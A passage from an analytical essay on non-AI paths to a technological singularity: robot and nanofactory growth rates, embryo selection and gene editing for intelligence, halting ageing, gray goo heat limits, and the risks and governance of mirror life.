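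It would also start slowly. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robot makers used the world's entire supply of certain precision gears, they could make about 500,000 a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 is plausible, with human workers still running the factories.

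In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) put nanotechnology at the end of a process that starts with AI surpassing people at mental work. They expect AI to then direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Next would come robot factories that build more robot factories, with a doubling time of around a year at first. Molecular machines would follow, and they could copy themselves faster because they are smaller. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of the top speed on animals, because the machines would need to be complex enough to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest a doubling time of days or weeks.

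Shortening the doubling time from a year to a few days depends on how quickly robots become easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings each time, the doubling time falls below a week in about six years, after 18 doublings. By then, one million robots would have become about 260 billion, more than 30 for every person alive. If it takes five, the number of robots would have to grow a billionfold, and the Earth would probably run out of room or materials first.

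Some readers of the post thought its estimates were too fast, and others thought they were too slow. One argued that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make new panels. Another replied that no law of physics requires this to take a year, since duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in a couple of days using sunlight. Others expected the prices of energy and raw materials to rise sharply. One reader thought a superintelligent AI might need only a laboratory and a few days to develop nanotechnology, so it would have little use for robot factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a reason why living things may not show the fastest possible growth. People can make a large short-term sacrifice to build infrastructure that speeds up later growth, but evolution can't produce organisms that do this to multiply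 faster.

In all these scenarios, AI ends the economy's dependence on human workers before nanotechnology speeds up growth. Nanotechnology could then matter a great deal. Binder found that even with free labour, growth would be limited by how fast machinery and buildings can be used to produce more of themselves, and a nanofactory could raise that limit.

Growth would still need demand, and a reader of Binder's first post asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which an economy that doubles annually would reach in a little over three years. For output to keep doubling after that, somebody would have to want far more than a comfortable life for everyone. Other readers thought the most likely candidates were governments in an arms race.

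## What genetic engineering could change in human minds and bodies

Vinge and Hanson thought nanofactories would fall short of a singularity mainly because they would leave human minds unchanged. Genetic engineering could change human minds. People engineered to be far cleverer than anyone alive would be superintelligent, so any singularity they caused would be a singularity in Vinge's strict sense. Changes to human bodies, lifespans and reproduction that did not affect intelligence could count as a singularity only in the broad sense.

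Whether genetic engineering of human minds could cause a singularity depends on how large the gains could be and how fast each generation could build on the last. For changes to bodies, it depends on whether they would be profound enough to end human affairs as people know them.

### Choosing among ten embryos

The mildest method is embryo selection. A laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each IVF embryo and calculates its polygenic score. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score instead of picking one at random, their expected gain is

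gain = m(n) · r · s

Here m(n) is the average number of standard deviations above the mean of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve. The accuracy r is the correlation between the embryos' scores and their true genetic values for the trait, and s is the standard deviation of those values among embryos with the same parents.

For IQ, s is about 7.5 points. IQ tests are scaled to have a standard deviation of 15. If genes account for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and half of that genetic variance lies between siblings, then s = 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. The highest of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selection with a perfectly accurate score would gain 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points. At an accuracy of 0.4, the gain would be about 4.6 points.

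Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, reached the same 11.5 points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they simulated ten million couples and assumed a spread of 7.5, although real siblings may differ more than that. The formula gives these gains for other numbers of embryos:

| Embryos | Average highest draw | Gain at perfect accuracy | Gain at an accuracy of 0.4 |
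|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 9.7 points |

The returns diminish quickly. At perfect accuracy, going from one embryo to ten adds 11.5 IQ points, and going from ten to a thousand adds only about 13 more. IVF patients usually have around five embryos, according to Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, and the best may not survive storage and the second best may not implant. Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of patients and found that selecting with the best genetic score available in 2016 would have added less than one IQ point.

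### How accurate the scores are

Researchers build polygenic scores by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people, and the scores partly reflect influences other than a person's own genes. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. Embryos from the same parents would grow up in the same home, so only the part of a score that predicts differences between siblings helps parents choose among them.

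In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev calculates how much embryo selection could raise IQ. A large study of siblings suggested that common genetic variants account for at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. The best genetic score he considered accounted for 4.9%. Even with a score that reached the 14% ceiling, choosing among ten embryos would raise IQ by about 6 points, which is less than the average difference of 8 points when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart.

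Gusev also describes a result that nobody has properly explained. In British data, the effects of variants on the IQ of children who carried them were negatively correlated (−0.59) with the effects of the same variants in their parents. He thinks an unknown distortion in the estimates is more likely than the variants really working in opposite directions, but either would make the estimates a poor basis for promises to parents.

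In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, claimed to beat Gusev's ceiling with a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the 14 points are the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without the test, parents would on average get a middling embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the expected gain is about half the gap, or 7 points. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated the gain at about 3 points.

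The 7 points are consistent with the company's other figures. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, a correlation of 0.44. Because this correlation is with ability itself and not with genetic values, the calculation uses the spread of siblings' actual IQs, about 10.6 points, and 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6 is about 7.2. The 19% includes a correction for the unreliability of the short test used to measure ability, which probably explains part of the gap between Nucleus's and Gusev's estimates. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) supports the higher figures, since it tested a new score on siblings in two studies and found that most of the score's predictive power came from direct genetic effects. But that score also underlies a commercial product, so it would be good for researchers with no commercial interest in it to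 repeat the test.

Even if the average gain really were 7 points, nearly one in four of the chosen children would be less intelligent than the average of their possible siblings, by the company's figures. The advertising industry's watchdog recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus stop implying it could pick out the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

Small gains in average IQ matter most at the extremes. If a group's average rises by 7 points, the share with an IQ above 130 nearly triples. The Live Science article quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, who expected people to be interested in a tool that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT. A gain of 7 points would nearly triple that chance if admission depended only on IQ.

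The effect on a whole society would still be small, because only a few per cent of children in rich countries are born through IVF. If 3% of births gained 7 IQ points each, the national average would rise by 0.2 points and the number of people above 145 by about a tenth. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century without any genetic selection. At that rate, the average would rise by the same 0.2 points in eight months.

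### Breeding in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom did not expect drastic effects from choosing among embryos in the next 50 years. They thought a second technology could change that. If scientists could turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could run many generations of selection before any child was born. The method, iterated embryo selection, has four steps:

1. Make a batch of embryos, read their DNA and keep the ones with the best scores.
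2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to the desired amount.

Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with 250 years or more for ten human generations. If every round gained as much as the first, ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add 46 points at an accuracy of 0.4 and 115 at perfect accuracy. Any real programme would gain less, because each round uses up some of the variation that selection depends on. Many of the variants in a polygenic score are also only markers that sit near the variants that affect the trait, and the reshuffling of chromosomes in each generation gradually separates the two.

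The method also has social drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that avoiding inbreeding would require using many donors or devoting a good deal of selection to removing harmful recessive genes. The children would be less related to their parents and more related to one another. Gwern guesses that the first batch of embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, so a programme would have to spread the cost over many families. In an abstract quoted in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls the idea "in vitro eugenics".

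EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. In 2016, Japanese researchers produced live mouse pups from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported a human child from such cells. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* explains that lab-grown eggs would give parents many more embryos to choose from in a single round, which is why fertility companies want the technology. By the formula, choosing the best of a thousand embryos, scored as accurately as Nucleus claims, would gain about 15 points.

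### Editing many genes at once

Editing could go further than selection because it can give an embryo variants that neither parent carries. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated the effect of changing variants that large studies have linked to common diseases. Changing ten variants per disease would cut lifetime risk from 5% to under 0.6% for Alzheimer's disease, from 10% to 0.2% for type 2 diabetes, and from 6% to 0.1% for coronary artery disease, but only from 15% to 9% for depression. The predicted reductions for diabetes and heart disease are so large because rare protective variants exist for both, and nearly everybody lacks them.

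Intelligence looks harder to edit. Visscher and colleagues note that a single variant usually shifts a trait by less than 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 points for IQ. Correcting an embryo's less favourable version on both copies of a chromosome would add less than 0.3 points, so a gain of 15 points would take more than fifty correct edits, and probably hundreds.

Nobody can edit tens or hundreds of variants today. Visscher and colleagues guess that this might become technically possible in about 30 years, and they list many reasons why the results could disappoint. Most known variants are markers, and researchers haven't yet found the DNA changes that cause the effects. Editing the wrong variants can reduce the benefit. In the model for coronary artery disease, ten correct edits cut the risk 32-fold, but the cut was less than tenfold if the two most important edits were mistaken. Editing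 tools also sometimes change DNA in the wrong place.

Even the right variants can do harm, because most of them affect several traits. A variant that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another, and its effects may differ between the womb and old age. Visscher and colleagues add that variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them.

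The most serious doubt is whether the models' predictions would hold for people unlike any who have lived. Ten perfect rounds of selection would give the average child an IQ of 215, which corresponds to about one person in 100 trillion, and only about 100 billion people have ever been born. The models assume that the effects of variants add up. Studies of people and breeding experiments with animals largely support this, but only within the range they cover. Breeders can push an animal far outside its old range, as they did with broiler chickens, which grow about four times as fast as chickens did in the 1950s. But many of these chickens have leg and heart problems. Breeders learned this by raising billions of birds, which nobody could do with children.

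*Nature* published the comment *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) alongside the paper. The case for editing is much stronger for disease than for intelligence.

### Twenty-five years per round

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require machines. A participant in the discussion of *SRG 4* restated it with people improving people instead of machines designing machines. Another participant replied that even a superhuman person wouldn't have the time or memory to be an expert in every field at once. In a separate reply, a participant argued that creating a greater intelligence might be beyond an ultraintelligent person, just as an ultraintelligent wasp might outdo every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer.

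Those objections concern whether the loop would start. Its speed is easier to work out. Each new cohort has to grow up before it can improve on the last, and people usually start doing research at around 25. If round k also takes d(k) years to invent and apply the next improvement, then n rounds take

(25 + d₁) + (25 + d₂) + … + (25 + dₙ) years

In Chalmers's speed explosion, each step takes half as long as the last, so the total time stays finite. With genetic engineering, cleverer people could shorten d, but not childhood. Suppose d starts at 30 years, Visscher and colleagues' guess for large-scale editing, and halves every round. Four cohorts would then take about 156 years, and each further cohort would take at least 25 more.

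A fixed generation time turns an explosion into ordinary exponential growth, as it does for self-copying factories, but the minimum here is 25 years instead of a day. If each cohort doubled the productivity of research and d shrank to nothing, productivity would grow by 2.8% a year, close to rates that rich economies have already had. Even if each cohort were ten times as productive as the last, productivity would grow by less than 10% a year, or about 17% if the children were ready for research at 15. These figures assume that each cohort replaces all older researchers at once, but in practice people work for 40 years or more.

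Iterated selection gets around part of this problem. All its generations are produced in a dish and only the last one has to grow up, so a programme could in theory make one large jump in about 30 years. MIRI's *New Paper* suggests that it might be the only technology, apart from copying brains into computers, that could raise human intelligence enough to affect how AI develops. If the jump were large enough, it would be a singularity in the strict sense, about 25 years after the children were born. The slow loop is a reason to doubt a biological explosion, but not a single large jump.

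### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) accepts that gains through eggs, sperm and embryos would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" and would not be a "Biosingularity". He expects one to come instead from adults he calls biohackers, who would edit a few of their own genes, then many, with the help of specialised AI that simulates the effects. Each improvement would make them better at designing the next, eventually leading to a biological superintelligence.

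Adults who edited themselves would not have to wait for edited children to grow up. If one round of self-editing took a year, a person could go through 25 rounds in the time an edited embryo takes to become a scientist. But other delays would replace the wait for children to grow up.

The first is access to the brain. *Designing babies* (2025), an article in *The Economist*, notes that some tissues, including the brain, are very hard to reach after birth, while an edit to an early embryo should end up in every organ. Visscher and colleagues make the same point about adult gene editing, which so far works on single genes with large effects. Many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is growing, so changing them in an adult might achieve little.

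The second delay is finding out which enhancements worked. Pearce admits that controlled trials of genetic enhancement in long-lived humans would take decades, and he expects biohackers to go ahead without them. But a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart. To detect a real improvement of one point, researchers would need to test about 400 people before and after the change, and more with a comparison group. A biohacker working alone couldn't tell a small gain from normal variation, so the loop would have no reliable feedback unless every step were large.

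Pearce's example shows how the steps could interfere with each other. In 1999 researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned faster but were more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person copying the change and then altering a second gene to dull the pain. He concedes that the number of things to consider grows quickly, and relies on software to handle it. In that case the speed of the loop would depend largely on how well software can predict how genes affect a brain, and the biohackers' growing intelligence would matter less.

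Pearce himself questions whether his feedback loop amounts to a singularity "in anything more than a metaphorical sense" and considers other candidates for the label, such as the birth of language and the Industrial Revolution.

### Halting ageing

Genetic engineering might change human life far more through changes to the body than through a few extra points of IQ, and ageing is the clearest example. An adult's risk of dying in a given year roughly doubles every eight years, and this doubling limits lifespan more than any single disease does.

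Suppose a treatment stopped the risk of death from doubling with age and held it at 0.07% a year, roughly that of a 30-year-old in a safe, rich country. People would still die of accidents, infections and violence. With a constant risk p, the average remaining lifespan is 1/p, or 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. Half of people would live more than 990 years, and about one in 1,100 would reach 10,000.

Curing diseases wouldn't come close to this. Halving the risk of death at every age would add only about eight years of life, because the risk doubles roughly every eight years as people age. Visscher and colleagues modelled edits for only a few diseases, which would add less. They mention that editing many genes might one day delay ageing itself, but nobody knows which genes to change. Researchers who tried it in embryos would also have to wait 60 years or more to see whether it had worked.

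If it did work, and worked in adults too, an annual death risk of 0.07% would cut deaths worldwide from about 60 million a year to fewer than 6 million. If births continued at about 130 million a year, the population would reach 20 billion after a century. If every couple had only one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the total would never exceed about twice the size of the first generation. Either outcome would be easier to manage than a factory that doubles twice a day.

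The change would also be gradual. The longest human life on record is 122 years, so a person who was 60 when ageing stopped would take more than six decades to break the record. But pensions, inheritance, careers, marriage and life sentences all assume that people die at familiar ages, and after a few centuries few of these could survive in their present form. This would meet the test of irreversible change without faster growth or a superhuman mind. Stopping ageing is a better candidate for a singularity in the broad sense than anything embryo selection offers.

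Very long lives might eventually require greater minds. In 1993 Vinge wrote that a mind of fixed capacity can't live forever, because within a few thousand years it would be repeating itself like a looped tape. In the 1998 exchange, he said he could imagine living a thousand or even ten thousand years, but that to live a million he would have to become something much greater. An average lifespan of 1,400 years without ageing is well within what he could imagine, so halting ageing wouldn't by itself lead to superhuman minds. People who also had the desire and the means to avoid fatal accidents would eventually reach his limit.

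### Human nature and equal rights

In his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known argument that biotechnology could end human history as people know it. He defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes, not the environment. He thought that equal rights depend on human nature because, beneath accidental differences such as skin colour, class and talent, all people share some essential quality that entitles them to equal respect, which he called "Factor X". If biotechnology gave some people a different nature, he argued, they and everyone else might no longer have any reason to treat each other as equals.

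Editing that made people permanently cheerful or docile would trouble him as much as editing that made them smarter. Pearce, by contrast, would like to reset people's moods so that everyone lives in varying degrees of happiness, and he points out that some mutations already remove the ability to feel pain. A society of people changed in this way might be alien to anyone alive now, even if none of them were smarter than the smartest person today.

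Bostrom replied in a 2005 article, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, that societies have repeatedly extended full moral standing to people they once excluded, and could do the same for modified people. People already differ enormously in talent and temperament, and equal rights have survived because laws and customs uphold them. Fukuyama would answer that these differences all lie within one species-wide range. But his Factor X is hard to define. If it is a particular capacity, such as moral choice or reason, people who had more of it would still have it, and their rights would be safe. If it isn't any particular capacity, it is hard to say which edits would destroy it.

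Fukuyama's practical worry, that genetic differences would harden into castes, has better support. Visscher and colleagues modelled inequality in disease risk as gene editing spread through a population. Inequality rose at first, and fell below its starting level only once more than half of the population had been edited. If only the rich used the technology, heart disease and depression might become diseases of the poor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity* (2016), the historian Michael Bess predicts a similar competition over many kinds of enhancement, in which each advance would raise the standard of normal performance and force people to upgrade repeatedly to keep up. He argues that societies had centuries to adapt to earlier shifts such as farming, but that this one may take only four or five decades, or a century at most.

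Such changes would shrink over generations if edited people had children with unedited people. An edit that adds 15 points to a person's genetic value for IQ would pass on about 7.5 points on average to their children and less than 4 to their grandchildren. A small edited minority who married outside their group would blend back into the population within a few generations. Lasting castes would form only if edited people married one another or edited their children in every generation. A lasting change to the whole species would require editing in most births. Even if every baby from now on were edited, edited people would not become the majority for more than 30 years.

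### Companies, laws and calls for a moratorium

Many countries permit embryo testing only to prevent serious disease, but in the United States companies can sell polygenic scores to parents with little oversight. One of them, Herasight, screens embryos for health risks and for height, longevity and IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Another company, Nucleus, offers to test for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence (CBS News, December 2026, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*).

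Doctors have mostly advised against polygenic screening of embryos. In December 2025 committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, concluded that it "should not be used clinically at this time". Other professional societies have given similar warnings, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. Evidence on diseases supports their caution. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by a breast cancer score with the usual grading of embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in their score ranking, and nobody knows whether that difference would affect a child's health.

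Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit editing embryos to make babies, according to Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, which is hostile to the practice. Britain and Canada are among those countries. Since 2015, budget laws in the United States have stopped the drug regulator from considering applications to do it. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* explains that editing patients' body cells is much less controversial because their children do not inherit the changes. British and American regulators have approved one such treatment, for sickle cell disease.

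As far as anyone knows, only one scientist has deliberately broken the taboo on editing embryos for reproduction. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls in China to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and many scientists called for a moratorium. In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year ban on the practice. Later that year a San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

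Public opinion may not prevent embryo editing for intelligence everywhere. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India favoured it, far more than in any other country. They think governments might allow it for fear of falling behind. Bess argues for postponing radical changes until societies have had time to judge the consequences. Some of that delay would happen anyway, because edited children would need time to grow up. If a ten-year moratorium held and doctors began editing embryos for intelligence as soon as it ended in 2035, the first of those children would turn 25 in about 2061.

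## Accidents with machines and organisms that copy themselves

A bacterium or molecular machine that escaped from a laboratory could multiply in minutes or hours, whether or not anyone wanted it to, while edited genes would spread through humanity no faster than people have children. People worry about AI for a similar reason, because they might start a process and then be unable to control or stop it. An accident that killed most of humanity would be a singularity in the broad sense, even without superintelligence.

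### Gray goo

Drexler gave the best-known warning in *Engines of Creation*. He imagined artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells, that crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. He also imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that feed on almost anything, spread like pollen on the wind, and turn all life on Earth to dust within days. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start this, and that people who had not prepared might be unable to stop it, since they already have trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

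The scenario became known as gray goo, though Drexler pointed out that the machines need not be gray or gooey. He found the name useful because it suggests that machines able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. They would be superior only in their ability to outcompete everything else.

In 2004 Drexler said he had feared the public would be so taken with nanotechnology's benefits, such as curing cancer, that it would ignore the dangers. He had not expected swarms of nanobugs to dominate the public's idea of the subject. He also blamed the scare for a wave of false scientific denials, as researchers in other kinds of nanotechnology tried to distance themselves from it.

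### The heat from fast replicators

Freitas quantified the scenario in 2000 and called it global ecophagy, meaning the eating of the environment. The machines would mainly consume living things because they supply both carbon and energy, while most rock contains very little usable energy. He estimated that the Earth has about 5 trillion tonnes of living matter, 23% of it carbon, which is enough for a little over a trillion tonnes of machines built mostly from carbon.

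The smallest machine that could do this might have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants would use up all that carbon in two to three hours. But after an accident at a single site, winds of 10 metres a second would take about a month to carry the machines around the world. A shortage of some element, most likely sulphur, could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

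Freitas thought waste heat would be a tighter limit. If building a kilogram of machine releases an energy E, then a mass M of machines that doubles in time T gives off heat at a rate of

P = M·E/T

If E is 100 megajoules per kilogram, one tonne of machines doubling every 100 seconds would release a gigawatt of heat, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor generates. The same tonne doubling once a day would release about 1.2 megawatts. So the faster the machines multiply, the hotter they run, and the sooner an infrared satellite could find them.

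Freitas concluded that replicators that warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. That figure covers only the last doubling, and by his own rule the whole period in which heat limits growth lasts twice as long. But he also overestimated the energy needed, because he counted 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter of it could become machines. His energy total is five times the chemical energy that he estimated all living things contain. The last column of the table counts energy only for the machines built.

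| Warming | Last doubling, according to Freitas | Whole heat-limited period, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 4.4 months |
| 19°C | 4 months | 25 days |
| 39°C | 7 weeks | 11 days |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 4 days |

Freitas noted that a more realistic value for how well the Earth sheds heat would add about 40% to these times, so replicators that warmed the planet by 4°C would take roughly six months. His main point still holds after these corrections, because 4°C of warming in half a year would be obvious. Replicators that kept the warming to a tenth of a degree would be much harder to notice, but they would need about 15 years. They would consume about 7% of living matter a year, and Freitas estimated that nature could regrow between 0.4% and 10% a year.

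Heat doesn't rule out Drexler's "days", though the Earth's surface would be close to the boiling point of water. The argument also depends on how much energy the machines need. Drexler thought they might eventually need only a thousandth as much, which would cut six months to a few hours. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and he expected early machines to be no more efficient than living cells.

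He also considered "gray dust", solar-powered replicators that float in the air and build themselves from carbon dioxide. Their heat would not reveal them, because they would run on sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. If they started evenly spread through the atmosphere, they could go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking nearly all of it in about three and a half hours. Spreading from one site would take much longer, and the sky would darken over one region first.

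### Whether anyone could stop it

Detection helps only if somebody can respond. Freitas recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites, research on countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves. He also estimated that a full defence might require about 10²¹ microscopic robots, which could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year using roughly 10 gigawatts.

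Hal Finney, who had taken part in the 1998 singularity discussion, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a vague debate but thought his contest between attackers and defenders was unfair. In Finney (2000), *Freitas on Gray Goo*, and in passages that Yudkowsky quoted with approval the next day, he objected that the defenders had some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, while the attackers could not even match the efficiency of green plants. He wrote that gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone could build such a defence. This is a fair criticism of the planet-wide defence, but it is weaker against the case for satellites, which could detect unexplained heat with ordinary instruments. That case still leaves open what anyone would do after detecting the heat.

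The best protection is that nobody has a good reason to build such a machine. Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that nanofactories could do the useful manufacturing instead. The Foresight Institute announced their paper as an answer to an "overactive fear of grey goo". Freitas had earlier thought that a machine able to eat living things would take long, deliberate design work and was very unlikely to arise by accident.

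The remaining danger is that someone makes the effort to build such a replicator. Phoenix and Drexler thought these replicators should be illegal. They considered weapons a more pressing concern, because weapons would be easier to build and would attract more money. Curiosity could also be a motive. Freitas singled out experiments meant to create general-purpose artificial life, in which researchers might let designs evolve instead of specifying them.

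### Asilomar and the Foresight guidelines

Biologists faced a similar question in the 1970s, when they first learned to join DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop some of these experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them as years passed without the accidents people had feared.

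Critics of Asilomar object that scientists regulated themselves and left the public out of decisions that affected everyone. Defenders reply that a wider meeting would have argued about every use of genetic engineering and might never have settled the safety question. Both points seem right, and a separate public discussion at the same time might have answered the critics without delaying the work.

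In 2000 the Foresight Institute published guidelines that applied a similar approach to molecular manufacturing. According to Hughes's *Global Technology Regulation*, they proposed machines that depend on particular resources or limit their own copying. A replicator that needs an ingredient found only in a factory could not copy itself elsewhere, just as a weakened laboratory bacterium cannot survive outside the lab. Freitas mentions another safeguard, the broadcast architecture, in which replicators carry no complete instructions and stop when a central computer stops sending them signals.

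The guidelines were voluntary, and nobody has yet built a machine they would apply to. Some people would go further and block assembler research altogether, and Freitas and Merkle list their argument first among the objections to designing an assembler. Freitas exempted living organisms from the moratorium he proposed because the American rules on recombinant DNA already covered them. Since then, biologists have identified a kind of organism for which such precautions may not be enough.

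### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which are mirror images of each other. The two forms don't fit the same other molecules, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life with all of these reversed. Evolution couldn't produce it from existing life, because a cell would have to reverse all its molecules at once.

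In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), summarised a 299-page technical report on the dangers. The group included researchers who had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most members had initially doubted that the risks were serious.

Mirror bacteria are a concern mainly because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells cut up an invader's proteins and display the fragments, but in experiments mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria often get into the body through small injuries or the lining of the gut, and a healthy immune system normally clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They wouldn't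 need special adaptations to each host, so they might infect many species of animals and plants.

Outside the body, mirror bacteria would also escape many natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many predators might not be able to digest them, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work on them. They could feed on fewer kinds of nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues think there are enough nutrients without handedness in nature, including inside hosts, for them to grow.

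Whether mirror bacteria would spread depends on whether they gain more from avoiding viruses and predators than they lose from finding less food. Ordinary *E. coli* in the wild divides about every 15 hours, and over time its cells die about as fast as they divide. Suppose a mirror version divided half as often, because it found less food, and died at a quarter of the usual rate. Its numbers would double every two and a half days, and one cell's descendants would weigh a tonne after five months if nothing else limited them. But if it died at two-thirds of the usual rate, its numbers would shrink. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many bacteria die from viruses and predators and how many starve or wash away, which varies from place to place.

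### Disagreements about the danger

Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so the warning is extrapolated from experiments with mirror molecules and from general biology. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that some predictions, such as whether mirror bacteria would outcompete ordinary ones, cannot be confirmed without creating the bacteria. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. The second effect matters most for microbes that have to grip or enter a host's cells, and less for those that only have to feed and multiply in the fluids around the cells.

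Scientists also differ about how soon mirror life could be created. In 2024, Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create it was at least ten years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The Straits Times article reports faster progress on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness, and cites an argument by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that a sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the time considerably.

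The largest practical disagreement is about where research on mirror biology should stop. Mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. One drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. Almost nobody wants to ban this work, but some of the same techniques would bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell.

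Adamala and colleagues reject the Asilomar approach of working carefully behind barriers. Laboratories have accidents even at the highest safety levels. In 1978 smallpox infected a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, that kept the virus. She died, but doctors stopped the outbreak by isolating and vaccinating the people she had met. Doctors might not be able to stop mirror bacteria with such measures. Mirror antibiotics could protect some patients and crops, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. Making the bacteria dependent on a laboratory nutrient would not be enough either, because they might evolve to live without it, or someone might deliberately make a version that doesn't need it.

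A ban on creating mirror organisms is reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. Mirror life might prove safer than feared, as recombinant DNA did, but the scientists at Asilomar could test their fears with weakened organisms and relax the rules gradually, and they expected large benefits from the research. A mirror organism would offer few benefits that researchers can't get from mirror molecules alone, and the first proper test of its danger would require creating one.

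### Decisions on mirror life

Adamala and colleagues recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders not pay for it. They also recommended limiting a few of the steps leading to a mirror cell and considering a system to monitor purchases of certain materials. They proposed no new restrictions on mirror-molecule drugs or on most research into synthetic cells.

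They also planned meetings in 2025 for other scientists to examine the evidence. In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. Scientists and officials met again in Singapore in September to work on recommendations.

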